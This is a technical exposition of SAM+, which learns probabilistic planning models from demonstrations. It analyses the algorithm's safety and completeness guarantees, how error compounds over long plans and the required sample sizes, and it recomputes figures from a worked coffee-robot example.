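Useful actions, however, appear often enough to learn from. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every useful action appears in at least half the expected number of trajectories. This follows from a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of independent events is likely to fall below its average.

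The learned model is **adequate** for an action if, in nearly all runs, the learned preconditions hold whenever the demonstrator takes the action, and the ranges that apply there are at most ε₂ wide.

To show this, Juba and Stern divide the literals by how often they are false when the demonstrator takes the action. Suppose the action is leaving with an umbrella and the literal is ¬has-coffee. If the robot already carries coffee in one run out of three, the recordings soon include such a run, and SAM+ drops ¬has-coffee from the preconditions. These runs also show whether the action makes ¬has-coffee true, which narrows the range for the probability of that effect. If the robot carries coffee in only one run out of 10,000, the false precondition may remain, or the range may stay wide, but this affects only those rare runs. Over all literals and useful actions, such runs account for at most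 another ε/4. The model is adequate for every useful action with probability at least 1 − δ/2, provided that each action appears often enough.

A narrow range still lowers the worst case by up to ε₂ for each of the |F| fluents at each of the L steps. Juba and Stern set ε₂ = ε(1 − ε)²/(2|F|L), which limits this total to ε/2. The three losses add up to at most ε.

The number of trajectories that the theorem requires is

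m ≥ 4096 |A|² |F|³ L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ)

The steep growth in 1/ε comes from three parts of the proof. One factor of 1/ε comes from waiting for actions that appear in only a small share of the trajectories, and another from waiting for literals that are rarely absent. The remaining 1/ε² comes from narrowing the ranges, because a range half as wide needs four times as many observations. For small ε, halving it takes about sixteen times as many trajectories. Reducing δ adds far fewer, because δ appears only inside the logarithm.

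The three results combine into a chain:

real success rate ≥ worst-case success probability of the planner's policy ≥ worst-case success probability of the shortened policy ≥ p − ε

where every term is an average over problems from D. The first inequality requires the ranges to be right, which adds another δ to the δ for adequacy and explains the 2δ in the theorem. The second requires the planner to find the policy with the best worst case. A planner that stops searching early still reports a valid bound for its policy, but that bound may be lower than p − ε.

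### What the guarantee depends on

New problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems. If they don't, the ranges remain correct, because the safety theorem does not depend on this distribution, but the planner may find only policies with low worst-case success probabilities. The loss depends on the size of the shift. If no type of problem becomes more than c times as common as it was in training, the argument with the shortened policy still works with cε in place of ε. The loss can therefore grow from 0.05 to 0.25 if some problems become five times as common. There is no bound on the loss for a type of problem that never occurred in training.

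Other guarantees can become invalid when the distribution changes. The bound in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* does not cover new combinations of missions or robots with damage outside the range it was calibrated on. Some methods are designed to allow for a limited shift. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), the basic guarantee is an expected success rate of 77.6 per cent in new environments, with probability 0.99 over the training data. A second version remains valid for any distribution of environments within a set distance of the training distribution, and it was tested by changing how the radius of the obstacles was sampled.

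The theorem guarantees success relative to the demonstrator, not the best possible policy. If the demonstrator solves 30 per cent of the problems, the theorem with ε = 0.05 guarantees 25 per cent, even if some policy could solve 99 per cent. Stern and Juba made the same point in 2017 about trajectories from a planner with limited memory or time. Those trajectories show which problems that planner can solve, not which problems are solvable.

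A planner using the learned model may still do better than the demonstrator. Suppose a gripper lifts a block with probability 0.7 and otherwise changes nothing, and the demonstrator always gives up after one attempt. The planner can find a policy that tries up to three times, which succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. The theorem does not guarantee such gains. It allows the planner to fall short of the demonstrator by up to ε, although the conclusion of the 2022 paper describes the optimal policy in the learned model as at least matching the demonstrations.

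Deng and Juba keep the same kind of completeness guarantee for effects that occur together. If the examples achieve goals from some distribution, with high probability the learned model has plans that achieve goals from that distribution.

### The guarantee when effects are certain

For deterministic actions, Stern and Juba call their guarantee "probably approximately complete". With probability at least 1 − δ over the trajectories, the planner finds a plan for a new problem with probability at least 1 − ε if every problem in the distribution is solvable, and at least μ(1 − ε) if only a share μ of them is. Since the plans are always correct, δ and ε apply only to failures to find a plan.

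For deterministic actions, the number of trajectories that Stern and Juba require grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε⁴, because one recording is enough to learn what an action does in a given state and there are no probabilities to estimate. Their proof also uses adequate models and removes rare actions, but their notion of adequacy concerns only the preconditions.

When the planner finds no plan, a user may conclude that the problem is unsolvable. Stern and Juba use Bayes' rule to work out how often that conclusion is wrong. If 90 per cent of problems are solvable and the planner misses 5 per cent of those, it finds no plan for 14.5 per cent of all problems. These are the 10 per cent that are unsolvable and the 4.5 per cent that are solvable but missed, so nearly a third of the problems that seem unsolvable have a solution.

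One of the two δ in the SAM+ theorem has the same meaning as the δ of deterministic SAM. It covers the chance that the sample leaves the model too restrictive. The planner then reports a low worst-case success probability or finds no policy, which warns the user. The other δ covers the chance that the sample makes a range wrong, a risk that deterministic SAM does not have. The planner may then report a bound that is too high, and the user cannot detect the error from the model. In the example with 95 per cent confidence, each δ is 2.5 per cent, so a user who relies only on the planner's bound, and is willing to leave some problems unattempted, runs a 2.5 per cent risk of having a model with a wrong range.

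## How error and risk add up over long plans

A long plan can fail because its actions are unreliable. A planner can also misjudge the plan's chance of success because the learned probabilities are slightly wrong. Both problems grow with the number of steps, but more recordings reduce only the misjudgement.

### Risk in the world

Suppose a robot has to complete 100 steps, each step works with probability 0.99, and any failure ends the attempt. The success probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and a planner with a perfect model would predict the same figure. For a 0.9 chance of completing all 100 steps, each step has to work with probability 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.99895, which is about one failure in 950 steps.

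Risk adds up much more slowly if the robot can notice a failure and try again. If each attempt at a step works with probability 0.9 and the robot may try up to three times, all three attempts fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. The robot then completes 100 steps with probability 0.90, compared with 0.00003 if it gets one attempt per step. Retrying lengthens the run from 100 actions to about 111.

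### Error in the model

Let ε₂ be the largest error in the probability of any single literal. We can see how much this error can matter after L steps by running the real world and the learned model side by side with the same random numbers, a technique called coupling.

Suppose the coffee robot gets wet with probability 0.90 when it leaves without an umbrella, but the learned model puts this probability at 0.88. We can decide both outcomes with one random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The real robot gets wet if u is below 0.90, and the simulated robot gets wet if u is below 0.88. Each robot gets wet with its own probability, and their outcomes differ only if u falls between 0.88 and 0.90, which has probability 0.02.

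One literal per fluent is missing in any state, so a step involves |F| such draws. The chance that the two robots differ after one step is therefore at most |F|ε₂. As long as they have not differed, they are in the same state and the policy picks the same action for both. Over L steps, the chance that they ever differ is at most L|F|ε₂. If they never differ, either both reach the goal or neither does, so

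|real success probability − predicted success probability| ≤ L|F|ε₂

If runs vary in length, L can be the average length, because a step adds error only if the run reaches it. With five fluents, an error of 0.001 per literal and 20 steps, the prediction is off by at most 0.1.

### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, a bound of this kind is called a simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Suppose every transition probability in a model is within α of its value in the real decision process. The lemma guarantees that any policy's total reward over T steps differs by at most ε between the two if α is of the order of (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states and G is the largest total reward that a run can collect. If the only reward is a one-time reward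 of 1 for reaching a goal, G is 1.

Later versions add up errors as the coupling argument does. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, by Jiang (2018), contains a lemma for total rewards between 0 and 1 that multiplies the error for each state and action by the number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, then sums the results. A badly learned action therefore does little harm to a policy that rarely takes it. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) has the same bound for the state itself. After H steps, the real and simulated distributions over states differ by at most the smaller of 1 and H times the error per step.

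When each step can earn its own reward, an early mistake can affect every later reward, so the loss grows with the square of the plan's length (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Reaching a goal is rewarded only once, so the error in the estimated probability of success grows at most in proportion to the plan's length.

The simple sum overstates the error for long plans because two runs can start to differ only once. If they stay together with probability at least 1 − η at each step, they stay together for L steps with probability at least (1 − η)^L. Lobel and Parr (2024) track this overlap in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and prove that the resulting bound on reward cannot be improved. In their example, the real process stays in a good state forever, while the model moves to a bad state with a constant probability at each step. The table compares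 the two bounds with the real risk, for a model error of η = 0.001 per step.

| Steps | Success if each step works with probability 0.99 | Success needed per step for 0.9 overall | Largest misjudgement, simple sum | Largest misjudgement, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.98952 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.99895 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99989 | 1 | 0.632 |

The two bounds are nearly equal whenever they are small enough to be useful. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from changing what the learner optimizes, not from a sharper analysis.

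Learned models nonetheless have a reputation for errors that grow much faster than this. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) argues that the likely cause is the error of a single step, because many systems minimize a measure of error that can be small even when the predicted distribution over next states is badly wrong.

The same can happen to SAM+ if its assumption of independent effects fails, as it does for the action that turns two coins both to heads or both to tails. Even if SAM+ learns the probability of each coin perfectly, its model puts half the probability on mixed results that never occur. The error per step is therefore 0.5, however many recordings there are.

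### Why the data grow with the square of the length

Keeping L|F|ε₂ below a fixed tolerance requires ε₂ to shrink in proportion to 1/L. SAM+'s "sometimes" range narrows like 1/√n, so doubling the plan length quadruples the number of chances needed, which gives the L² in the completeness theorem. For literals that always or never appeared, doubling the plan length only doubles the number needed.

The square comes partly from the formula for "sometimes", which allows for the worst case, a probability near one half. Suppose a plan uses one action 100 times and the action fails with probability 0.001, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.905. To predict this to within about 0.05, the learner must estimate the failure probability to within 0.0005. If the range is allowed a 0.001 chance of missing the true value, the SAM+ formula needs 15.2 million uses to reach that half-width. The observed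 frequency of such a rare failure varies far less than the formula allows for, and by the usual normal approximation about 43,000 uses are enough.

In general, the error bound grows more slowly with plan length if error is measured by relative entropy (KL divergence), which adds up exactly over the steps of a run. Pinsker's inequality, which Jiang (2024) uses for single steps, limits the difference in any probability to the square root of half the relative entropy. Good estimates from n chances have a relative entropy of order 1/n per literal, so after L steps the error in the success probability is at most of order √(L|F|/n). By this argument, the data must grow in proportion to L rather than L² to keep the error fixed. The argument applies to a fixed policy and requires estimates that never give a possible event zero probability.

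### A step in the proofs that fails

In their completeness proof, Juba and Stern treat the error as a multiplicative factor instead of using the additive argument. They claim that the lower bound on the probability of a k-step trajectory is at least 1 − kε₂|F| times the trajectory's real probability.

This fails when a real probability is small. Suppose a literal appears with probability 0.001 and the range for that probability is 0 to 0.02. Any trajectory in which the literal appears then gets a lower bound of 0, but with five fluents the claimed factor for one step is 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9.

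Kearns and Singh also convert additive errors into multiplicative ones, but they handle small probabilities first. They call a transition small if its real probability is at most β. A run of T steps takes at least one small transition with probability at most βNT, so they can bound the error from ignoring those runs. In the remaining runs, an additive error of α changes each probability by a factor between 1 − α/β and 1 + α/β. They choose β = √α to balance the two errors.

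This repair requires much more data, because the permitted error now shrinks as 1/T² and the number of visits required to each state grows as T⁴. For SAM+, it would replace L² with L⁴.

The additive argument repairs the proof without this drawback. If the probability that a fluent's missing literal appears lies between a and b, the lower bound for the literal appearing is a, and the lower bound for it not appearing is 1 − b. They sum to 1 − (b − a), which is less than 1 by only the width of the range. The lower bounds for one step, added over all next states, equal the product of these sums over all fluents, which is at least 1 − |F|ε₂. Each step therefore loses at most |F|ε₂ of probability, and a run with an average of L steps loses at most L|F|ε₂.

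The rare event above still has a lower bound of 0, but leaving it out adds an error of only 0.001. The completeness theorem therefore holds with the same tolerance and the same L² factor. The repaired bound is slightly better, because Juba and Stern divide L by (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₃) to allow for runs that stop early, and the additive argument doesn't need this division.

### SAM+ with ordinary PPDDL planners

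Most planners that read PPDDL expect a single number for each probability. Juba and Stern therefore show how to turn the interval model into an ordinary PPDDL model for plans of up to L′ steps, where the user chooses L′.

The idea is to forbid an action wherever its ranges are still wide, and to use the midpoints everywhere else. SAM+ drops a literal from an action's preconditions as soon as one recording shows the action in a state without it. The converted model drops the literal only after n such recordings, where n is at least

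- 8|F|²L′² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε²) · ln(4|F||A|/δ) if the literal newly appeared in some of them but not all;
- 2|F|L′ / (ε(1 − ε)²) · ln(2|F||A|/δ) if it appeared in all of them or in none.

These thresholds guarantee that every range the planner uses is at most ε₂ = ε(1 − ε)²/(2|F|L′) wide. For example, the robot can't leave with an umbrella while carrying coffee until the recordings contain enough exits with coffee to show whether it spills the coffee. If both literals of a fluent are below the threshold, the model never allows the action. Deng and Juba likewise permit actions only in states where their model is accurate.

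An extra recording can make the converted model stricter, which never happens with SAM. Suppose a literal has never appeared and has been absent in enough recordings to pass the lower threshold. If it appears once in the next recording, the higher threshold applies, and the literal becomes a precondition again. The planner may then be unable to use a plan that it could use before.

The midpoints are k/n for a literal that appeared k times in n chances, 1 − ln(2|F||A|/δ)/(2n) for one that always appeared, and ln(2|F||A|/δ)/(2n) for one that never did. When a range contains the real probability, its midpoint is within ε₂/2 of that probability.

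### Which safety claim survives

Juba and Stern's Theorem 4 gives two safety guarantees for the converted model. First, any action the model allows is really possible, which is certain because the new preconditions include all the old ones. Second, with probability 1 − δ, the model's success probability for any plan of at most L′ steps is at most (1 + ε) times the real one.

The proof of this second part multiplies each step by a factor of 1 + |F|ε₂/2. With five fluents and ε₂ = 0.04, the factor is 1.1. If an action makes a literal appear with probability 0.001 and the midpoint estimate is 0.02, the error of 0.019 is within the permitted 0.02, but the estimate is twenty times the true probability.

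The theorem itself is also false, even without an unlucky sample. Leaving the office with an umbrella never gives the user coffee, but the converted model gives user-has-coffee a positive probability, ln(2|F||A|/δ)/(2n), because it uses the midpoint of a range that starts at 0. If the goal is for the user to have coffee and the plan is to walk out and stop, the real success probability is 0 and the predicted one is positive, so multiplying the real probability by any factor cannot give the predicted one. This happens with every training set that lets the robot leave while the user has no coffee.

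The coupling argument proves an additive version instead. With probability 1 − δ, and for every policy of at most L′ steps,

|predicted success probability − real success probability| ≤ L′|F|ε₂/2 = ε(1 − ε)²/4

With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.02. If the predicted success probability is 0.95, the real one is then at least 0.93, whereas the printed theorem would guarantee only 0.95/1.1, or about 0.86. The additive version is of little use for rare events, because if the model gives an accident a probability of 0.001, the real probability could be as high as 0.021.

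The completeness theorem for the converted model needs only the additive version. It guarantees a success rate of at least p − 3ε, where p is the demonstrator's success rate. One ε accounts for demonstrator runs longer than L/ε steps, which make up at most an ε fraction of the total by Markov's inequality. The other two account for predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low.

Juba and Stern also require too few trajectories for their proof. They set L′ to L/ε but require no more trajectories than for the interval model, where L′ = L is enough. Following their constants, the proof needs 1/(2ε²) times as many as they state, or 50 times as many for ε = 0.1, so the requirement grows with 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε⁴.

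### Errors that all point the same way

Errors in the estimates for different actions partly cancel over a long plan, but an error in one action's estimate compounds each time the plan repeats that action. Suppose each action in a 100-step plan works with probability 0.99, and the learner's estimate for each is 0.005 too high or too low. If the plan uses 100 different actions and the direction of each error is random, the predicted success probability is usually within about 5 per cent of the true value, 0.366. If the plan uses one action 100 times and its estimate is 0.995, the prediction is 0.606.

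A planner can overestimate a long plan's chance of success on average even when the learned probabilities for individual actions are correct on average. Suppose the learner has 100 recorded uses of an action that works with probability 0.99. In 37 per cent of training samples the action never fails, so the observed frequency is 1 and the planner predicts certain success for 100 uses in a row. Averaged over all training samples, the predicted probability of 100 successes in a row is about 0.53, while the true probability is 0.37.

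A range protects against errors that add up over a long plan because it allows for an error in the same direction every time. The range also only has to be right once, so the confidence 1 − δ is the same whether the robot uses an action once or a thousand times.

### A worst case chosen afresh at every step

The usual planning method lets an imagined opponent, called nature, pick the worst probabilities again at every step, although the real probabilities are fixed but unknown. Iyengar studied both versions in 2005 and considered the fixed version appropriate for estimation errors, but settled for letting nature choose again at each step because the fixed version was too hard to compute, according to the argument quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024).

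Suilen and colleagues explain that if every state and action has its own separate range, the two versions give the same worst case for policies that depend only on the current state. Nature's worst choice in each state is then the same on every visit. SAM+ uses one probability for a literal in many states, so letting nature choose a different value in each state can make the worst case worse.

Lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states, one action, and a reward of 1 each time the state stays the same. Nature may send both states to the first state, send both to the second, or mix the two with any probability. If it can choose again at each step, it can make the state switch every time, so the total reward is 0. If it must keep one mixture, the total reward is positive.

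The gap is very large if the goal in this example is for the state to stay the same at least once in ten steps. With fresh choices, the worst-case success probability is 0. With one fixed mixture λ, the state switches ten times in a row with probability (λ(1 − λ))⁵, which is at most 1/1,024, so the worst-case success probability is above 0.999.

Two things limit the extra pessimism for SAM+. If a plan needs the same literal to appear at every step, the lower end of its range is always the worst choice, so choosing afresh at each step makes no difference. A gap arises only if the plan needs the literal to appear in some states and not in others. The coupling argument also holds for any choice inside the ranges, so even with fresh choices the worst case is at most L|F|ε₂ below the real success probability. The extra pessimism disappears as the ranges narrow.

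Letting nature choose again each round also ignores the value of learning during execution. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the robot doesn't know which is which. If the actions' effects stay fixed, the robot can pick at random once and learn which action is right, so in ten rounds it reaches the good state 9.5 times on average. If nature may swap the actions every round, the robot can guarantee an average of only 5.

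### Replanning

A policy picks an action for every state that may arise, so a robot following one already responds to the state it sees after each step of a long plan. If the planner found the best policy the first time, planning again after each step with the same model and goal brings no improvement. Replanning does help a planner that works with fixed lists of actions or stops searching early.

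Replanning removes model error only if the robot also updates the model. Jiang (2018) analyses one such method, which computes the best policy for the current model and runs it to estimate its real return. If the return falls well short of the prediction, the method collects more runs until some state-action pair has enough data, replaces that pair's entry in the model, and plans again. The number of runs depends on how many entries are wrong and grows with the fourth power of the horizon, but it does not depend on the number of states.

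The guarantee is good only if the model stays optimistic while the method repairs it. Jiang's counterexample is a grid with a barrier that has one gate. The model's only error is that it shows the gate as closed. No policy in the model reaches the goal, so the robot can't tell from the model's prediction where to look and has to try the obstacles one by one.

SAM+ is designed to forbid whatever the recordings do not cover, so an agent that replans with its model would never try the gate. Jiang's method also finds errors by running policies that do worse than predicted. Finding errors this way is acceptable in a simulator or a warehouse, but not in the setting Stern and Juba started from, where one failure can be severe or final.

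### Dividing a risk budget

Chance-constrained planning limits the probability that the whole plan fails, for example to 10 per cent. The planner can enforce this limit by dividing it among the steps. If the shares add up to 10 per cent and each step's probability of failure stays within its share, the plan fails with probability at most 10 per cent, whether or not failures at different steps are related.

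Splitting a total failure limit of 0.1 equally over 100 steps allows each step a failure probability of 0.001, close to the exact value of 0.00105. Unequal shares permit more plans. Suppose one step goes through a narrow doorway and fails with probability 0.05, and the other 99 steps fail with probability 0.0005 each. Equal shares rule this plan out because of the doorway, but its total is 0.0995, which is within the limit.

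With a learned model, the planner should use the upper end of the estimated range for each step's failure probability. For an action that never failed in n recorded uses, SAM+'s upper end is ln(1/δ′)/n. Meeting a per-step share of 0.001 takes about 6,900 uses when δ′ is 0.001. If the action failed once, the "sometimes" formula applies and the number of uses needed rises into the millions.

The risk budget limits the risk of an execution only if the ranges are right, so it cannot include δ, the allowed probability that they are wrong. Adding up each step's share of the budget counts any failed step as a failed plan, even where the policy could recover. A planner that computes the worst-case success probability is more precise because it accounts for recovery.

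Suppose each attempt in the retry policy from the beginning of this section fails with probability 0.12 instead of the estimated 0.10. The success probability over 100 steps, with up to three attempts each, falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Multiplying 111 actions by an error of 0.02 gives 2.2, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't change by more than 1.

### Shorter plans

Other things being equal, halving the length of a plan halves the bound on how far its risk can be misjudged, or gives the same bound with a quarter of the data. But length is a poor guide to risk itself. A plan of ten steps that each work with probability 0.999 fails about 1 per cent of the time, while a one-step shortcut that works with probability 0.9 fails 10 per cent of the time. The retry policy is also longer than the one without retries, but far safer.

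A user who cares about one long plan can avoid accumulating error by testing the plan as a whole. Each run either succeeds or fails, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,500 runs are enough to estimate the plan's success probability to within 0.05, with at most a 0.001 probability of a larger error. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the plan's length. But the estimate holds only for that plan, start and goal, and the robot has to survive the runs that fail.

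## The bounds worked through on a small robot domain

The coffee robot's domain is small enough to check every SAM+ bound by hand. Only two of its seven actions, leaving the office without an umbrella and walking back without one, have random effects. Each wets a dry robot with probability 0.9. In their worked example, Juba and Stern ran SAM+ on four trajectories. All four start in the office with a dry robot, no umbrella and no coffee. The goal is for the user to have coffee and the robot to be dry.

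| Trajectory | Actions | End |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | leave without umbrella | outside, wet |
| T2 | leave without umbrella, buy coffee, return without umbrella | in the office with coffee, wet |
| T3 | leave without umbrella, buy coffee, return without umbrella, deliver | goal reached |
| T4 | get umbrella, leave with it, buy coffee, return with it, deliver | goal reached |

A robot that goes without an umbrella and gives up once it is wet produces T1 with probability 0.9, T2 with probability 0.09 and T3 with probability 0.01. A robot that fetches the umbrella always succeeds.

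The published table has the robot in T3 returning with an umbrella, although it holds none. This must be a slip, because Juba and Stern's 0.905 chance of getting wet on the way back is 95/105, and the 105 walks include those from T3. In real data, such a slip would give SAM+ a recording of the umbrella walk by a robot without an umbrella. SAM+ would then drop has-umbrella from that walk's preconditions and allow an impossible action. One wrong action label is therefore enough to break the part of the safety theorem that otherwise holds with certainty.

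### Leaving the office without an umbrella

T1, T2 and T3 all contain this action, taken from the same starting state. SAM+ keeps every literal that held in that state, so it learns the preconditions in-office, ¬has-umbrella, ¬is-wet, ¬has-coffee and ¬user-has-coffee, of which only the first two are real.

For the effects, Juba and Stern allow each range an error probability of δ′ = 0.1. The robot got wet in one exit out of three, and the margin is √(ln 20 / 6) = 0.71, so the range for is-wet is 0.33 ± 0.71, which covers 0 to 1. The robot never gained an umbrella or coffee, and the user never gained coffee. The upper end of the range for each of these three effects is ln 10 / 3 = 0.77.

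If each trajectory occurs 100 times, there are 300 exits. The margin for is-wet shrinks to 0.07, and the upper end for the effects that never occurred falls to 0.008.

The range for is-wet is now 0.26 to 0.40, which excludes the real probability of 0.9. The mismatch comes from the sample rather than the formula. If exits wet the robot with probability 0.9, the chance of seeing 100 or fewer wet exits out of 300 is below 10⁻¹²⁰. Juba and Stern chose equal numbers of each trajectory for illustration, and they note that this may not be realistic because T1 is more likely than T2 and T3. The theorem covers only recordings of real executions in their natural proportions. A more realistic set in the same example has 895 copies of T1, 95 of T2, 10 of T3 and 1,000 of T4, so the robot gets wet in 895 of 1,000 exits.

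### What the learned model forbids

In the four trajectories, the robot never acts after getting wet, because T1 and T2 stop at that point. SAM+ therefore makes ¬is-wet a precondition of all seven actions, and more copies of the same trajectories don't change this.

The real preconditions for walking back without an umbrella are being outside and having no umbrella. The learned preconditions also require the robot to be dry and carrying coffee, and the user to have no coffee. A wet robot outside the office has no permitted action in the learned model, although it could actually buy the coffee, walk back and deliver it with no chance of failure.

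This does no harm when the goal requires a dry robot, since a wet robot has already failed. But a user who wants coffee and doesn't mind a wet robot may start a problem with the robot already wet. No plan then exists under the learned model, although the real success probability is 1. SAM+ allows an action for a wet robot only after the demonstrator has recorded a wet robot carrying it out, which never happens if the demonstrator always stops when the robot gets wet.

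### Ranges for the whole model

An error probability of 0.1 per range is too high for 90 per cent confidence in all 70 of the model's ranges together. For that, the safety theorem requires δ′ = 0.1/70, or about 0.0014. The table shows how this smaller value changes the learned action of leaving without an umbrella when each trajectory occurs once or 100 times.

| Literal | Real probability | 3 exits, δ′ = 0.1 | 3 exits, δ′ = 0.1/70 | 300 exits, δ′ = 0.1 | 300 exits, δ′ = 0.1/70 |
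|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬in-office | 1 | 0.23 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.992 to 1 | 0.978 to 1 |
| is-wet | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| has-umbrella, has-coffee, user-has-coffee | 0 | 0 to 0.77 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.008 | 0 to 0.022 |

With three exits, every range is now 0 to 1, so the model gives the planner no information about what the action does. With 300 exits, the margin for is-wet is 0.11 instead of 0.07. (Dividing by three again, to allow for SAM+ choosing its formula based on the data, would raise the margin to 0.12 and the 0.022 to 0.026.) The whole-model guarantee covers 70 times as many statements, but its ranges are about 1.6 times as wide for random effects and 2.8 times as wide for the others.

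The first row uses the "always" formula from Juba and Stern's theorem paper. The worked example omits that formula, so its range for ¬in-office after 300 exits is 1 ± 0.07, nine times wider than necessary.

### Printed figures that need correcting

The worked example also converts the result to ordinary PPDDL, where an effect that never occurred is assigned the midpoint probability ln(2|F||A|/δ)/(2n). Several of the printed numbers do not follow from the formulas.

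| Figure in the worked example | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that never occurred, 300 exits | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Effects that never occurred, 1,000 exits | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Effects that never occurred, 105 walks back | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Getting wet on the way back, 105 walks | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Copies of T3 in the second count | 19 | 10 |
| Number of actions | 6 | 7 |

The 0.3 is the serious error, because a planner that used it would expect a robot that walks in with coffee but no umbrella to find, three times in ten, that the user already has coffee. Leaving δ out of the formula gives 0.002 for the 1,000 exits, which may explain that figure.

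In the first row, Juba and Stern give these effects a single probability of 0.01, which agrees with its formula but lies outside the range printed beside it, 0 to 0.008. The range was calculated with δ′ = 0.1 and the single probability with δ′ = 0.1/70. Using 0.1/70 for both gives a range of 0 to 0.022, with a midpoint of 0.011.

### A bound for a plan that never fails

The plan in T4 always works, so its real success probability is 1. To see how much of that SAM+ can guarantee, we can multiply the lower ends of the ranges along the trajectory. The plan has five steps, and each step has five fluents that must change or stay as expected, which makes 25 factors. The bound depends on the number of recordings as follows, with δ = 0.1 for the whole model:

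- one copy of each trajectory: 0;
- 100 copies of each: 0.25;
- the realistic set of 2,000 trajectories, 1,000 of them T4: 0.85.

The demonstrator in the realistic set reaches the goal in 1,010 of 2,000 runs, because it goes without an umbrella in half of them. A planner that maximises the worst case always fetches the umbrella and is guaranteed to reach the goal with probability at least 0.85. Raising that guarantee to 0.95 takes about 3,200 recordings of T4, because each of the 25 factors could have an accident that was never observed.

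### Ten steps with a loss of 0.1

Keeping the loss L|F|ε₂ to 0.1 over ten steps with five fluents requires ranges no wider than ε₂ = 0.1/50 = 0.002.

For an effect that never or always occurs, the width is ln(700)/n, so about 3,300 recorded chances are enough to bring it down to 0.002. For a random effect, the width is twice the margin, so reaching 0.002 takes 2 ln(1400)/0.002², or about 3.6 million chances, each of which is a trip out of the office without an umbrella.

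The bound requires millions of recordings largely because we asked for the same width everywhere. Suppose the ten-step plan includes only one unprotected walk in the rain. We can then give the is-wet range a width of 0.05, which takes about 5,800 walks, and divide the remaining 0.05 among the other 49 factors, which takes about 6,400 recorded uses of each action. The loss is still at most 0.1, with a few thousand recordings instead of millions.

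A tighter confidence interval also helps. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for probabilities close to 0 or 1. It contains every probability under which a count at least as extreme as the observed one would not be too unlikely. For 895 wet exits in 1,000, at δ′ = 0.1/70, SAM+'s formula gives a range of 0.835 to 0.955, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.92. This is half as wide, and SAM+'s formula would need four times the data to match it. Both are valid only if the number of draws is fixed in advance.

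### The theorem's sample size

The completeness theorem tells a user how many trajectories are enough before anyone has collected them. Suppose the demonstrator's runs take five steps on average, as in T4, and the user wants 90 per cent confidence in a success rate within 0.1 of the demonstrator's. Then ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and L = 5, and the theorem requires

m ≥ 4096 · 7² · 5³ · 5² / (0.9⁴ · 0.1⁴) · ln(4 · 5 · 7 / 0.05) ≈ 7.6 × 10¹³

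At one minute per run, a single robot would need 144 million years. The number is a product of four factors.

| Step in the proof | Factor |
|---|---|
| Chances needed to narrow the range of a random effect to 0.00162 | 6.0 million |
| Waiting for literals that are absent in only 1 run in 5,600 | 11,200 |
| Waiting for actions that occur in only 1 run in 280 | 560 |
| Slack in the theorem's constant | 2 |

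The second and third factors are twice the rarity in each row because the proof allows for only half the expected number of occurrences. The first factor comes from treating every literal as a random effect with a probability near one half. In the coffee domain, only two of the 70 action-literal pairs are random effects, and both have a probability of 0.9.

Even the general theorem doesn't need the factor of 560. The proof first requires enough runs that contain an action, and then, among those runs, enough in which a literal is absent. But it defines "rarely absent" as a share of all runs, so one count over all runs is enough. The proof makes no guarantee about runs in which the robot takes an action while a rarely absent literal is absent, and these already include the runs with rarely used actions. Without this factor and the slack, the theorem needs about 6.8 × 10¹⁰ trajectories, a thousandth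 of the printed number.

That is still far more than this robot needs. If the demonstrator always fetches the umbrella, every run is a copy of T4, and 1,723 copies bring the worst-case success probability to 0.9 at δ = 0.05. The theorem's upper bound is 44 billion times as large. It must be enough for every domain with five fluents and seven actions and for every demonstrator, including one who uses an essential action once in 280 runs, so it does not show that any particular domain needs that much data.

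### No published experiment with SAM+

Experiments could show how much data SAM+ needs in practice, but none appear to have been published. The theorem paper contains only proofs, and the worked example uses recordings that Juba and Stern made up. *Action Model Learning Guarantees* (Juba, 2024) reviews the whole family of SAM learners and their guarantees but reports no test results. The abstract of Deng and Juba's paper mentions no experiment either. *Passive Algorithms*, the list of learners in the AMLGym testing package, includes SAM and three others, all for classical planning, where effects are certain.

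The closest comparison is deterministic SAM. Its bound was hundreds of trajectories even in a toy domain, but its experiments needed at most two. SAM+ needs more than two, because no method can estimate a probability of 0.9 from two trajectories.

A first test on the coffee domain would take little compute. A program could simulate thousands of training sets, count how often all the ranges contain the real probabilities, and plot the worst-case success probability against the number of trajectories. But the simplified version favours SAM+ because Juba and Stern designed it to have independent effects.

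The original version, from Dearden and Boutilier's *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, has a sixth fluent for rain and four actions that can all fail. Moving wets the robot only if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella, so no single probability of getting wet is right in every state. Juba and Stern avoid this by removing the rain fluent and splitting the move into four actions.

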